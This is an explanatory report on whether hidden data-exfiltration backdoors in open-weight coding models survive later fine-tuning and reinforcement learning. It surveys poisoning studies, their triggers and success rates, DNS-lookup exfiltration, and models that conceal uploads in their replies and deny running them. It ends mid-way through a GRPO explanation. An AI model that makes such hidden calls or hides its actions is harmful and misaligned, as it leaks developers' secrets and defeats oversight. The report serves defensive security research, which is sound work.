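# Can a fine-tuned or distilled coding model carry hidden data-exfiltration behaviour that later training fails to remove?

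## Coding agents, backdoors and how one could reach a developer

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and access the network. A programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent works through the code until it has a result to return. Many developers of coding agents start with an open-weight model, called the base model, and train it further for their own purpose. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine its output) and run the model.

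The new developer did not choose what the base model learned and usually cannot look it up. Most of what the model learned is why the developer downloaded it. But it may also have learned to do something that happens rarely and that the developer never sees, such as sending passwords to a stranger when a certain phrase appears in a file. Sending data to someone not authorised to have it is called data exfiltration.

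### From text to action

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To let it act, surrounding software, often called a scaffold or harness, gives it a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request such as "open this file" or "run this shell command". The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model, which writes its next call. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

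The company Cursor, which makes a code editor, sets out the loop formally in a report on its own coding model, Composer 2. In the notation of the Cursor Research Team (2026), in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the agent receives a task *x* and takes actions *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, each of which brings back a response *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The model draws each action from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it:

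π(*aᵢ* | *x*, *a*₁, *y*₁, …, *aᵢ*₋₁, *yᵢ*₋₁)

The responses the model receives are file contents, command output and web pages, so text that neither the user nor the developer wrote can change what it does next. The model's actions also have real effects. Composer 2, for example, can read and edit files, run shell commands, and search a codebase or the web.

A hidden behaviour matters more in an agent than in a chatbot because an agent's bad tool call takes effect when the harness runs it, which may be before anyone has looked, while a chatbot's bad sentence does nothing until a person believes it. The engineer Gold (2026), in *Why I Won't Run Untrusted Models in My Coding Agent*, concludes that people should use a model in a coding agent only if they would just as willingly run any program its supplier sent them. That is about right for an agent that runs commands without asking on a machine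 with ordinary permissions, but too strong for one locked in a container that holds no secrets. Approval prompts also help, but only if the person approving the commands reads them.

Self-hosting a model does not by itself prevent data exfiltration. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, an October 2026 post by Cohere, which sells competing models, describes a common belief among companies and government contractors that data cannot leave the building if the model runs on their own servers. Self-hosting does stop prompts and source code from routinely going to the supplier's servers, but the harness still acts on what the model writes. If the agent's machine holds credentials and can reach the internet, a tool call can send those credentials out. To prevent this, developers have to limit which commands the harness may run and which addresses the machine may reach, wherever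 the model is hosted.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model and that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a phrase, a date or a kind of request, and in a coding agent it can be in the user's prompt or in a file the agent opens. Without the trigger, the model is meant to behave like a model without the backdoor.

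Two conditional probabilities describe how well a backdoor works. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, define them in the form most of the field uses:

attack success rate = P(hidden behaviour | trigger present)

false triggering rate = P(hidden behaviour | trigger absent)

An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a false-trigger rate close to zero. To estimate them, Zhan and colleagues took 100 partial agent sessions containing the trigger and the same 100 without it, let the model continue each one once, and counted how often it wrote the malicious tool call. Their attack success rate therefore counts attempts, and whether any data would have left depends on the harness and the network. Zero false triggers in 100 clean sessions is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 3%.

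The two rates combine with a third number that the developer does not know, the share *p* of inputs that contain the trigger:

P(hidden behaviour) = *p* × attack success rate + (1 − *p*) × false triggering rate

Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in one input in 100,000, and the attack always succeeds when the trigger is present and never fires otherwise. SWE-bench Lite, a common test of software agents, has 300 tasks. If those tasks resembled ordinary use, the chance that at least one contained the trigger would be about 0.3%, so the model could get an excellent score with its backdoor intact.

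A backdoor with a low attack success rate can still pose a substantial risk, because an attacker may get many tries. If the rate is 2% and the tries are independent, a model exposed to the trigger 50 times has roughly a 64% chance of producing the hidden behaviour at least once.

Attackers also face a trade-off in choosing a trigger. Banerjee, who studies the integrity of AI systems at the research institute IAPS, points out that a backdoor triggered by something common would activate in many places, so someone would plausibly notice it in testing before release. A backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase is harder to detect but affects only the codebases where the phrase occurs. For this reason, he says he is unsure how worried to be about simple backdoors. A narrow trigger is still a serious risk for a developer worried about credential theft, because the attacker needs to reach only that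 developer's codebase.

### Backdoor, artefact or injection

If a log records an agent trying to upload a file nobody asked it to upload, a planted backdoor is one of at least three possible explanations.

In prompt injection, the malicious instruction arrives in the input, and the attacker doesn't change the weights. For example, a web page or a project's documentation might tell any AI agent that reads it to send certain files somewhere, and the model complies. With a backdoor, the input contains only a trigger, and the model's response to it is encoded in the weights. The logs can look similar, because in both cases an outsider may have put text into a file for the agent to find. Giving the same input to an unrelated model helps to tell them apart, because an injected instruction can work on any model that follows it, while a trigger has no special effect on a model that wasn't trained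 to respond to it.

Another explanation is a training artefact, an unwanted behaviour that training produced unintentionally. Such artefacts are common. While training Composer 2, for example, the Cursor Research Team saw the model start to leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments and at times stop using any tool except the terminal. The team watched for such habits and sometimes added rewards to correct them.

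A training artefact can also have a trigger. Banerjee describes a security researcher who posted so many jailbreak prompts (texts written to defeat a model's safety training) on the social network X that xAI's Grok 4, trained partly on posts from X, learned to drop its safeguards when given a short cue associated with him. Banerjee calls this an inadvertent backdoor and finds no evidence that the researcher intended it. Under this report's definitions it is a training artefact, though it works much like a planted backdoor.

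A backdoor differs from an artefact in that the people who trained the model intended it, though this distinction matters less to a developer whose credentials have leaked. The behaviour alone may not show whether it was intended, which makes it hard to classify the upload that Cohere says one of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models attempted in a test sandbox.

### Who controls each step

A coding model passes through several stages before it reaches a user, and different people control them. The table shows the stages when a model's maker releases the weights and another developer trains the model further. Not every model goes through every stage, and the order varies.

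| Step | Who controls it | Where an outsider could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the public web | The base model's maker | By publishing text that the maker then collects |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT): the model learns to imitate example outputs | The maker, then the new developer with its own examples | Through the examples, usually with inside access |
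| Reinforcement learning (RL): software or people score the model's own attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely | The maker, then the new developer | Through the tasks or the scoring, usually with inside access |
| Adapter: a small set of added weights changes the base model's behaviour | Whoever trains the adapter, often a third party who shares it | By supplying the adapter |
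| Distillation: a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs | The student's developer runs the training; the teacher's owner controls the teacher | Through the teacher or its outputs |
| Deployment: someone installs the finished weights and connects them to tools | The company or person running the agent | By replacing the weights with altered ones |

Banerjee compares the main routes for planting a backdoor from the standpoint of a large AI company. Pretraining is the most exposed stage, because anybody can put text on the web, but it gives an attacker the least control. The company's filters may discard the text, and later training could remove its effect at several points. The data for SFT and RL mostly come from private sources, so an attacker needs an insider, who can see the filters and prepare data that passes them. An attacker who swaps the weights at deployment bypasses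 every defence of the training data.

A developer who downloads a base model is more exposed than the model's maker, because the attacker could be anyone at the maker's company or anyone who has broken into it. The maker would not have to get a backdoor past its own filters. Zhan and colleagues study this case, in which the attacker supplies the weights and an unsuspecting developer controls the SFT and RL that follow. The attacker knows what kind of work the agent will do and which harness it will use, but never sees the developer's training data.

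A model may also pass through an intermediary before it reaches a developer. Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the main public site for sharing models, reported in its spring survey that independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of them adapt base models or quantise them (store the weights at lower precision so they fit on smaller machines), then redistribute the result. A developer who downloads such a copy is trusting the intermediary as well as the original maker, unless signed records tie the copy to its source.

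A developer who can download a model's weights still cannot easily inspect them. Gold compares weights to a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read. A developer who had the training data could at least look for strange examples. Banerjee suggests also running the whole training set back through the finished model to see what sets off bad behaviour, which might expose both a backdoor and its trigger. He adds that this would be expensive and would require proof that nobody had altered the data. Most downstream developers lack the data to try either method. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

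### Composer 2 and the scale of reuse

Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on another company's weights. The base model is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. The Cursor Research Team chose it based on how efficiently it would run and on internal tests of how well it predicted Cursor's own code, what it knew about programming and how well it kept track of state. These are sensible criteria for choosing a coding model, but a model with a rarely triggered backdoor could also do well on them.

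Cursor then continued pretraining the model on a large collection made up mostly of code, first with sequences of about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and then with sequences of up to 256,000. It followed this with a short round of SFT on coding tasks. Finally, it ran large-scale RL in environments built to resemble real Cursor sessions, with the same tools as the finished product. This last stage could change every weight in the model. Moonshot controlled the early stages of training and Cursor controlled the later ones, so anything hidden in the base model would have had to survive all of Cursor's training to reach a user. Composer 2 illustrates this arrangement, but it is not an example of a compromised model.

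Many other projects also start from an open model. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 leading open language models and counted their derivatives, the fine-tuned versions and adapters that other people built from them and shared on Hugging Face. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. They excluded models with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on local machines.

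Counts of Qwen derivatives vary widely by source. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, listed 151,448, with 180 to 210 more added each day. The number had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's news story on the latest edition, *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Alibaba's own count is over 300,000, according to Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026).

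Reuse extends beyond hobbyists and small models. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the August report, most open models above 100 billion parameters released in the United States from January to July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some were only quantised or converted copies, but these would also carry over a hidden behaviour unless the conversion disturbed it. Researchers depend on open weights too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44.0% of the 2026 papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one.

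None of these figures count coding agents separately, and the public counts miss much of the commercial work. A company that downloads a base model once, trains it privately and sells access to the result may add one download to the counts but no derivative model.

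## What has been shown about hidden tool calls, and how hard they are to notice

Researchers have repeatedly trained open-weight models to make tool calls that nobody asked for while still doing most of their ordinary work. In the first demonstration of 2026, *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues built a terminal assistant from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. When the date in its instructions falls in a particular year, the assistant does what the user asked and also uploads the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys.

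*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) presents an attack called Back-Reveal. Its agents answer questions about livestreaming, dementia care or AI coursework, and can look up stored details about the user. When a question contains certain ordinary words from the field, the agent reads those details and sends them out in what looks like a search request.

In October, *Model-as-a-Trojan*, by Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) of the security company JFrog, described a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters that makes a hidden call without needing a special word or date. It does so on the first turn of any conversation in which it can use a shell (a tool that runs typed commands). The call reads a secret (here a fake one) from the machine and sends it to an outsider. A month later, *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) for Microsoft's Defender researchers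 and AI Red Team, dealt with coding agents specifically. It discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

All of these attacks enter after pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether an outsider could attack earlier, through the pretraining data (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). They trained three small models from scratch on poisoned data, then used clean data to turn each into a command-line agent. When the trigger appeared, the agents tried to download and run a program from the attacker's server. Such a program could steal data or do anything else the agent's permissions allowed.

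The table compares the measurements from four of these studies.

| Study | Models | Trigger | Test cases | Attack success rate | False triggering rate | Ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallakonda and colleagues | One, 4 billion parameters | A date in a chosen year | 100 requests, repeated at 21 randomness settings | 99.6% on average | 0.7% on average | Lower on all seven, by up to 24 points |
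| Zhang and Pei | Three, 7 to 20 billion | One to five topic words | 1,000 queries with the trigger and 5,000 without, per configuration | 94.3% to 98.8% | 0.1% to 1.2% | Less than 1% lower on one chat test |
| Haryati and Zychlinski | One, 8 billion | A shell tool on the first turn | 45 combinations of tool-call format and sandbox condition | 40 of 40 | 0 of 5 | 12 of 12 tasks, against 11 of 12 for the base model |
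| Hu and colleagues | Three, 0.6 to 4 billion | A rare string, or a common kind of file path | About 1,000 requests per trigger, 32 tries each | Largest model, per try: 1.8% for the string, 50.9% for the path | At most 0.06% | Within about a point of an unpoisoned model after pretraining |

Pallakonda and colleagues describe 100 test requests, but their published rates differ by multiples of 1/89, which suggests that they scored about 89. They repeated the same requests at 21 settings, which shows that the behaviour is stable but doesn't give 21 times as much evidence about how the model would handle new requests.

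### Rarity of the trigger

The chance of setting off a backdoor depends on who is testing and when. If the trigger is a date, requests that give the real date will contain the trigger only once the chosen year arrives. The behaviour could therefore get through an early evaluation and then suddenly appear in almost every session when that year begins. Changing the date in the model's instructions would expose it early, provided the tester thought to do this and watched the tool calls.

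Testing would probably expose the model in *Sleeper Cell* sooner. Its false triggering rate averaged 0.7% and reached 2.2% at one setting. If each request independently triggered it at the average rate, a test of 300 requests would have about an 88% chance of producing at least one unauthorised upload before the chosen year. Testers would still have to check the tool calls, because a test that scores only final answers would miss the upload.

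Back-Reveal's false triggering rate was between 0.8% and 1.2% when the trigger required one topic word, and 0.1% for all three models when it required five. But Zhang and Pei measured this on general-purpose queries, while a person vetting a livestreaming assistant would ask about livestreaming. Some of those questions would contain the full trigger and set off the behaviour. Others would contain only part of it, and the rate on general queries is weak evidence of how often those would set it off by mistake.

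Every coding agent with a shell supplies the trigger in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, so the behaviour is hidden only from someone who tests the model as a plain chatbot. Anyone who connected it to a shell and read the first command would see the problem. Haryati and Zychlinski had 25 trials, across the main test and a later one that varied the model's instructions, in which nothing indicated that a tool was available. The model made no call in any of them, but with so few trials, the actual rate of false triggering could still be as high as about 11% (at 95% confidence).

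The file-path trigger that Hu and colleagues studied is harder to catch. It responds to paths containing a particular company's name, which are rare on most machines but common on that company's own. An outside tester might therefore never use such a path, but the company's employees would in their normal work, so the attacker would not need to put anything on the company's machines. The largest model also reacted to paths absent from its poisoned training text about as often as to those in it (92.0% against 92.2% of requests, counting a request if at least one of 32 tries produced a hit).

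This result weakens the trade-off Banerjee describes between reach and detection, at least for an attacker with one target in mind. But it doesn't show that the trigger is precise. Hu and colleagues describe clean prompts that are ordinary shell tasks, and don't report trying set-up requests that name other companies. A model that also reacted to those would be easier for outsiders to discover.

### Normal benchmark scores

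Developers often choose a base model by its benchmark scores, so a backdoor that lowered them would put some people off. Pallakonda and colleagues' model scored lower than the original on three benchmarks, although they describe it as competitive. Its score fell from 81% to 75% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 79% to 66% on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and from 81% to 57% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

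The researchers suggest treating such a fall in truthfulness as a possible sign of tampering. It's a weak sign, because they did not compare the model with one that had received the same training without the backdoor. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can lower other scores by itself, so a developer might reasonably blame the fall on that. The developer would also see that accuracy on terminal tasks, which are probably what they wanted the model for, had risen from 45% to 88%.

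Zhang and Pei found much smaller losses on MT-Bench, which rates a model's chat answers out of ten. Their 7-billion-parameter model, for example, fell from 7.89 to 7.82, not much more than the variation between runs. MT-Bench tests conversation, so it doesn't show whether the models became worse at using tools.

Hu and colleagues made a better comparison, because they trained clean and poisoned models in the same way. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%. After all the later training, the poisoned models began with the right command on 67.2% of shell tasks, against 64.6% for the clean model. They gave exactly the expected command on 11.5%, against 11.9%. The backdoor therefore didn't visibly reduce performance. Even a loss of several points could go unnoticed, because a developer who downloads a model doesn't have a clean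 version to compare it with.

A coding benchmark can also miss a backdoor that is active during the test. Haryati and Zychlinski gave their model six coding tasks with a shell available and no secret to steal. The model made its unauthorised call at the start of every task, found nothing, and then passed all six. The scoring checked only whether the code worked, but an extra command would have appeared in the tool log each time. Their full set of twelve tasks is too small to rule out a moderate loss of ability.

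### Silence in the answer and the reasoning

A model's tool calls and its reply to the user are separate outputs, and training can change one without the other. In *Sleeper Cell*, the written reply mentioned the upload in only 0.16% of responses to requests with the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026), a September follow-up by Pallakonda and colleagues, found that SFT alone was enough to keep the reply silent about the upload and reach a success rate of at least 99.6%. Although the March results had suggested otherwise, adding RL did not make the backdoor more reliable.

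Haryati and Zychlinski also asked their model what it had run, and in ten trials it never disclosed the hidden command. A typical reply was that it had no view of its own internal operations. They also tried system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model not to run commands without being asked, but it ran the hidden command in all 20 trials. These instructions were only input to the model, and the harness did not enforce them.

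Some models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a reviewer more to read. In one conversation that Haryati and Zychlinski reproduce, a short line presents the hidden call as a routine start-up check. In Back-Reveal, the model looks up the user's stored details as if to personalise its answer, which many legitimate assistants also do. Both explanations sound reasonable, so a reviewer would have to ask whether the task needed the action.

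Pallakonda and colleagues report that the concealment became less reliable at high temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and they recommend testing suspicious models that way. The evidence for this is thin, because the model revealed the upload only about three times in the whole experiment, an average of 0.14 times per setting.

The harness is a better place to look for hidden tool calls than the model's replies, because it can record every call regardless of what the model writes to the user. *SilentCall* therefore recommends that monitors check an agent's actions instead of its replies.

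### Resemblance to legitimate traffic

Even someone who reads the log may not recognise a malicious call, because coding agents constantly run unfamiliar commands and contact outside servers. Back-Reveal hides the stolen details in the address of what looks like a documentation search. Zhang and Pei tested two filtering products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, and more than 98% of the attacker's replies that contained only relevant information got through.

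The experiment tested only filters that examine what comes back from the outside server, and by then the stolen data had already left in the request. It shows that developers should not rely on such filters to stop a leak, but not that a filter on outgoing requests would fail. A long, unreadable string in a search address could reveal the attack, and so could a request to an unknown server right after the agent has read private data. Zhang and Pei recommend checking for these signs and restricting agents to approved servers, but they tested neither measure.

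Haryati and Zychlinski sent their data out through domain-name lookups, which computers use to find a website's numerical address. Many locked-down sandboxes still allow these lookups. With all other outside traffic blocked, the attack worked in five of the six tool-call formats they tried. They confirmed this by recovering the fake secret from the lookup records, which is stronger evidence than counting suspicious commands.

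They then allowed lookups only for approved domains. The model still made the call, but nothing reached the attacker, and the refused lookups appeared in the log. The command was also easy to recognise once known, because it was character-for-character identical in all 42 trials where the model issued one. A developer who had never seen it would not know to search for it, but could still question why the agent made a network lookup to answer a question about the capital of France.

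A monitor that checks each call before it runs can look for such mismatches without access to the model's weights. The one in *SilentCall* caught every malicious call in its test, but its designers had built those attacks themselves. Its false-positive rate was 1.73%. If that rate held in ordinary use, an agent making 1,000 harmless calls would set off about 17 false alarms, which a security team might accept more readily than a programmer who had to clear each one by hand.

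### How much poisoned data it takes

Inspecting a sample of the training data may miss an attack, because the harmful part can be very small. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models needed roughly the same number as the smaller ones, even though they trained on far more clean text. In the main experiment, however, the trigger made the model produce gibberish, which is much easier to learn than a working tool call that steals data.

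The published numbers for tool calls are higher. Across 161 training runs, *SilentCall* found no backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned fine-tuning examples. These examples aren't directly comparable to the 250 documents, because they were used at a different stage of training and taught a different behaviour. As in the work of Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. But an attacker can't add them without limit, because a heavily poisoned dataset also made the model misbehave on ordinary requests.

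Hu and colleagues used much more poisoned text, about half a million documents, or 0.1% of their pretraining data. It looked like ordinary technical writing, so a filter searching for strange text would have found little. With the file-path trigger, the model produced the malicious command on 50.9% of single tries. The headline success rate of 92.7% counts a request as successful if at least one of 32 tries produced the command.

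Repeated tries help an attacker, but less than the single-try rate suggests. With the rare string, the largest model produced the command in 1.8% of single tries. If every try had the same independent chance, about 44% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 tries, but the measured figure was 10.5%. Some requests evidently triggered the behaviour much more often than others, and some almost never triggered it. Estimates that assume the same independent chance for every exposure, including the 2% example earlier in this report, can therefore be too high.

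The file-path trigger worked far better than the rare string, but Hu and colleagues tested the two on different kinds of tasks, which may explain part of the difference. They tested the path with set-up requests, where downloading a script is often a natural step. They tested the string with other shell tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison with the rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the trained agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, but for only 0.8% when there was 20 times as much poison. They attribute this reversal to chance, because they trained only one model at each level. A few thousand documents can therefore create a weak backdoor, but this result doesn't establish a minimum.

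Some attacks need no poisoned training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could backdoor a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. The method, called Lazarus, requires no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Even complete, clean training data would not rule out such an edit, although Microsoft found that frontier AI agents could spot the altered weights.

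### How far the results carry

The models in the table have between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, has more than a trillion. Larger models may be easier to backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' tests of three model sizes, success with the file-path trigger over 32 tries rose with size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. But results for the middle size ranged from 24% to 84% when only the random seed for training changed. These results are a reason to test larger models, but they are too few and too variable to predict a success rate for them.

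The tasks were also small. Pallakonda and colleagues mainly tested single requests and say that they did not study long sequences of tool use. Hu and colleagues tested single responses to shell requests. A commercial coding agent may work for hours, with thousands of lines of code and command output following its original instructions. A trigger could lose its effect in that much text, or it could have many more chances to appear. Zhang and Pei estimated how much data leaks over a whole conversation, but they calculated this from single-turn results and assumed a cooperative user, so their estimates don't show which effect to expect.

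The demonstration closest to everyday programming comes from the security company ProjectDiscovery. As Haryati and Zychlinski summarise it, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters made OpenAI's coding agent Codex read a project's credentials and send them away when a trigger phrase appeared. ProjectDiscovery reported 100% activation, no false triggers on clean prompts and a training cost below $50. This suggests the attack can work cheaply in a real coding agent, although the percentages don't show how many prompts the company tested.

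In all four studies in the table, the people who built the backdoor also chose the test. They knew the trigger and could measure its effect directly, which is the right way to find out whether an attack works but shows little about whether a developer would notice it. Finding that out would require testers who didn't know what was wrong with the model, or whether anything was.

Several of the researchers also work for companies that gain when customers worry about untrusted models. JFrog and ProjectDiscovery sell security products, and Microsoft sells Defender. This is a reason to be careful with claims about how common or unstoppable the threat is. There is less reason to doubt that hidden tool calls are possible, since Zhang and Pei, who work at a university, got similar success rates with three different models. Hu and colleagues worked partly at Anthropic, which sells closed models, but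 their finding is awkward for any company that trains on public web text.

Only Hu and colleagues ran a full round of clean training on their models after planting the backdoor. The other success rates in the table are for models as the attacker left them.

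## What ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to an inherited backdoor

Training a downloaded model on clean data often weakens a backdoor in it but doesn't reliably remove it. In the published tests, the attack success rate after such training ranged from zero to 100%. Where the backdoor did weaken, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused most of the drop. Reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards only finished tasks weakened the backdoor very little, and in a few runs the attack succeeded more often afterwards.

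The developers in these tests suspect nothing. They want a better agent, and any effect on the backdoor is a by-product.

### Three coding models through SFT and RL

Zhan and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a coding company's situation. They used three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, in SWE-agent, a harness for fixing software bugs. Acting as the attacker, they first trained each model to upload a project's credentials file to an outside server whenever it read code containing a certain comment. They then acted as a developer who had downloaded the backdoored models.

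The developer's SFT used 5,000 recorded sessions in which an agent had fixed a bug. Each model went through 3,000 weight updates with eight sessions per update, which is nearly five passes through the data. It then went through 150 steps of RL on tasks from a pool of 1,600. An attempt that fixed the bug earned the full reward. One that changed the code without fixing it earned partial credit for resembling the known solution, and one that changed nothing earned zero. The attacker's data, the developer's SFT data and the test sessions all came from different tasks.

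The table gives the attack success rate at each stage. In the main test, the trigger could appear anywhere in a session. In the early-trigger test, it appeared at the first opportunity, when the agent had done little or no work.

| Model | On release | After SFT | After RL | Early trigger, after SFT | Early trigger, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
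| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Supervised fine-tuning made a large difference, while reinforcement learning made almost none. The rise from 6% to 12% could well be due to chance, since it amounts to six extra hits in 100 tests after a single training run.

All of these figures have wide margins of error. Seven hits in 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. Zhan and colleagues also had the model always choose its most probable next word fragment, so a session in which the upload was a likely but second-best choice would usually count as a miss. An agent that samples its output more randomly could leak more or less often than the rates in the table.

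Even a 7% attack success rate matters if an attacker gets many tries, and the developer would have seen no sign of the backdoor. Whenever Zhan and colleagues checked the models during RL, none made the malicious call in the 100 test sessions without the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only this false triggering rate, and can't use it to judge whether the training has gone on long enough, because it is zero whether the attack success rate is 7% or 20%.

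The low success rates also come from attacks that were not specially designed to survive later training. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7-billion-parameter model in advance to make its backdoor persist, the attack success rate was 74% after the same SFT and 76% after RL. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that backdoors designed to persist survived clean fine-tuning almost intact, though the models tested were not coding agents.

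### The cost of planting the backdoor

The attack made the largest model noticeably worse at coding tasks. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, and the backdoored version solved 20. A developer who had downloaded the backdoored model from an intermediary, and could still get the original, might have noticed the drop by running the benchmark on both.

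The developer's training didn't repair the damage. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 16 tasks after SFT and 14 after RL. During SFT, its average error on the training examples fell from about 0.22 to below 0.03 while its score on new tasks slipped, which suggests it was largely memorising the examples. Few developers would release a model in that state. The 30-billion-parameter results show that a backdoor can survive training that went badly, but they are weaker evidence on whether it would survive a successful run.

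The attack did no such harm to the smaller models. The original 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models solved no tasks in this harness. The backdoored versions solved 8 and 13, probably because the attacker's training data consisted of agent sessions, which taught the models how to use the tools. The 7-billion-parameter model then improved to 20 tasks after SFT and 27 after RL, which would have pleased a developer following the benchmark, but its attack success rate was 20% after both stages.

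### Why clean examples weaken a backdoor only indirectly

An SFT example can directly teach a model to ignore a trigger only if it contains that trigger followed by normal behaviour. A developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor normally has no such examples, so none of the updates directly trains the model to ignore the trigger.

The backdoor can still change, because a model uses many of the same weights for different behaviours. An update that improves ordinary bug fixing also slightly changes how the model responds to the trigger, which may weaken the hidden behaviour, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. Zhan and colleagues calculated that a first update on clean coding data would weaken the backdoor in all three of their models, which fits the steep fall they then measured. The attack success rate also went up and down during SFT, so the result depends partly on when the developer stops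 training.

*Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, a study of backdoors that disappear when users fine-tune a model, offers another explanation. It finds that conventional backdoor training often leaves the model in a very narrow region of weight settings, outside which the backdoor stops working. Clean fine-tuning would then only need to move the weights out of that region to remove the backdoor, even if it didn't target the backdoor specifically.

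Both explanations also suggest why some of the backdoor might remain. As a model gets better at reproducing the developer's examples, the updates to its weights tend to become smaller, so whatever is left of the backdoor at that point may stay.

If the developer's data do contain the trigger, ordinary SFT should correct the backdoor directly and probably fast. The JFrog researchers' model, for example, made its hidden call at the start of any conversation in which it had a shell. Sessions recorded from a clean coding agent would contain that situation thousands of times, each time followed by a normal first command. The correction is a prediction from how SFT works, since JFrog's demonstration didn't include such training.

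The same goes for a trigger made of file paths that contain a company's name. The paths would be in the data if that company fine-tuned the model on clean sessions from its own machines, but another company's sessions would rarely include them. Clean training is therefore least likely to correct the behaviour behind rare triggers, which are also the hardest to find in testing.

### Longer training and fresh data

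Zhan and colleagues tested whether longer training would reduce the remaining 20% attack success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 sessions, which doubled the developer's SFT, lowered the rate only to 17%.

They continued training from a copy saved near the end of that run, once on the same sessions and once on 4,871 sessions the model had never seen. The rate stayed at 16% for another 800 updates on the same sessions, and fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on the new ones.

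New data therefore look much more useful than repetition, but the comparison isn't clean. The run with new data was almost four times as long. It also used sessions in which the agent had failed to fix the bug, which developers usually leave out because they don't want the model to copy failures. Zhan and colleagues did not establish whether the model was still as good at its job afterwards. At 2%, the behaviour had also not been completely removed.

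The choice of data also mattered in an earlier version of the experiment, in which Zhan and colleagues had not fully separated the attacker's tasks from the developer's. Such overlap could happen in practice when both draw on the same public collections. After SFT, the attack success rate was 49% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 40% for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 8% and 20% in the main experiment. Very few complete sessions appeared in both datasets, so simple repetition of poisoned material can't explain the difference. How much of the backdoor survives SFT evidently depends on details that a developer can't check.

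This earlier version also contains the best evidence that RL can strengthen a backdoor. When the trigger came early in the session, the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate rose from 51% before RL to 70% after it. With 100 tests, a 19-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance in the testing, although a second RL run might have produced a different result.

Zhan and colleagues do not establish what caused such increases. RL may have made the model better at using tools in general. Their test counted only correctly formatted tool calls, so a model that made fewer formatting mistakes could have a higher count even if the link between the trigger and the upload were no stronger.

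### What a reward for finished tasks leaves out

For RL, Zhan and colleagues used a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same task several times, and training compares the attempts with each other. If there are *G* attempts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of attempt *i* is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

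Here "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic method, every action in an attempt receives the same advantage, including actions that did not affect whether the attempt succeeded.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug and receives a reward of 1 for each attempt that passes the software's tests and 0 for each that doesn't. If four pass, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each failed one has −1.

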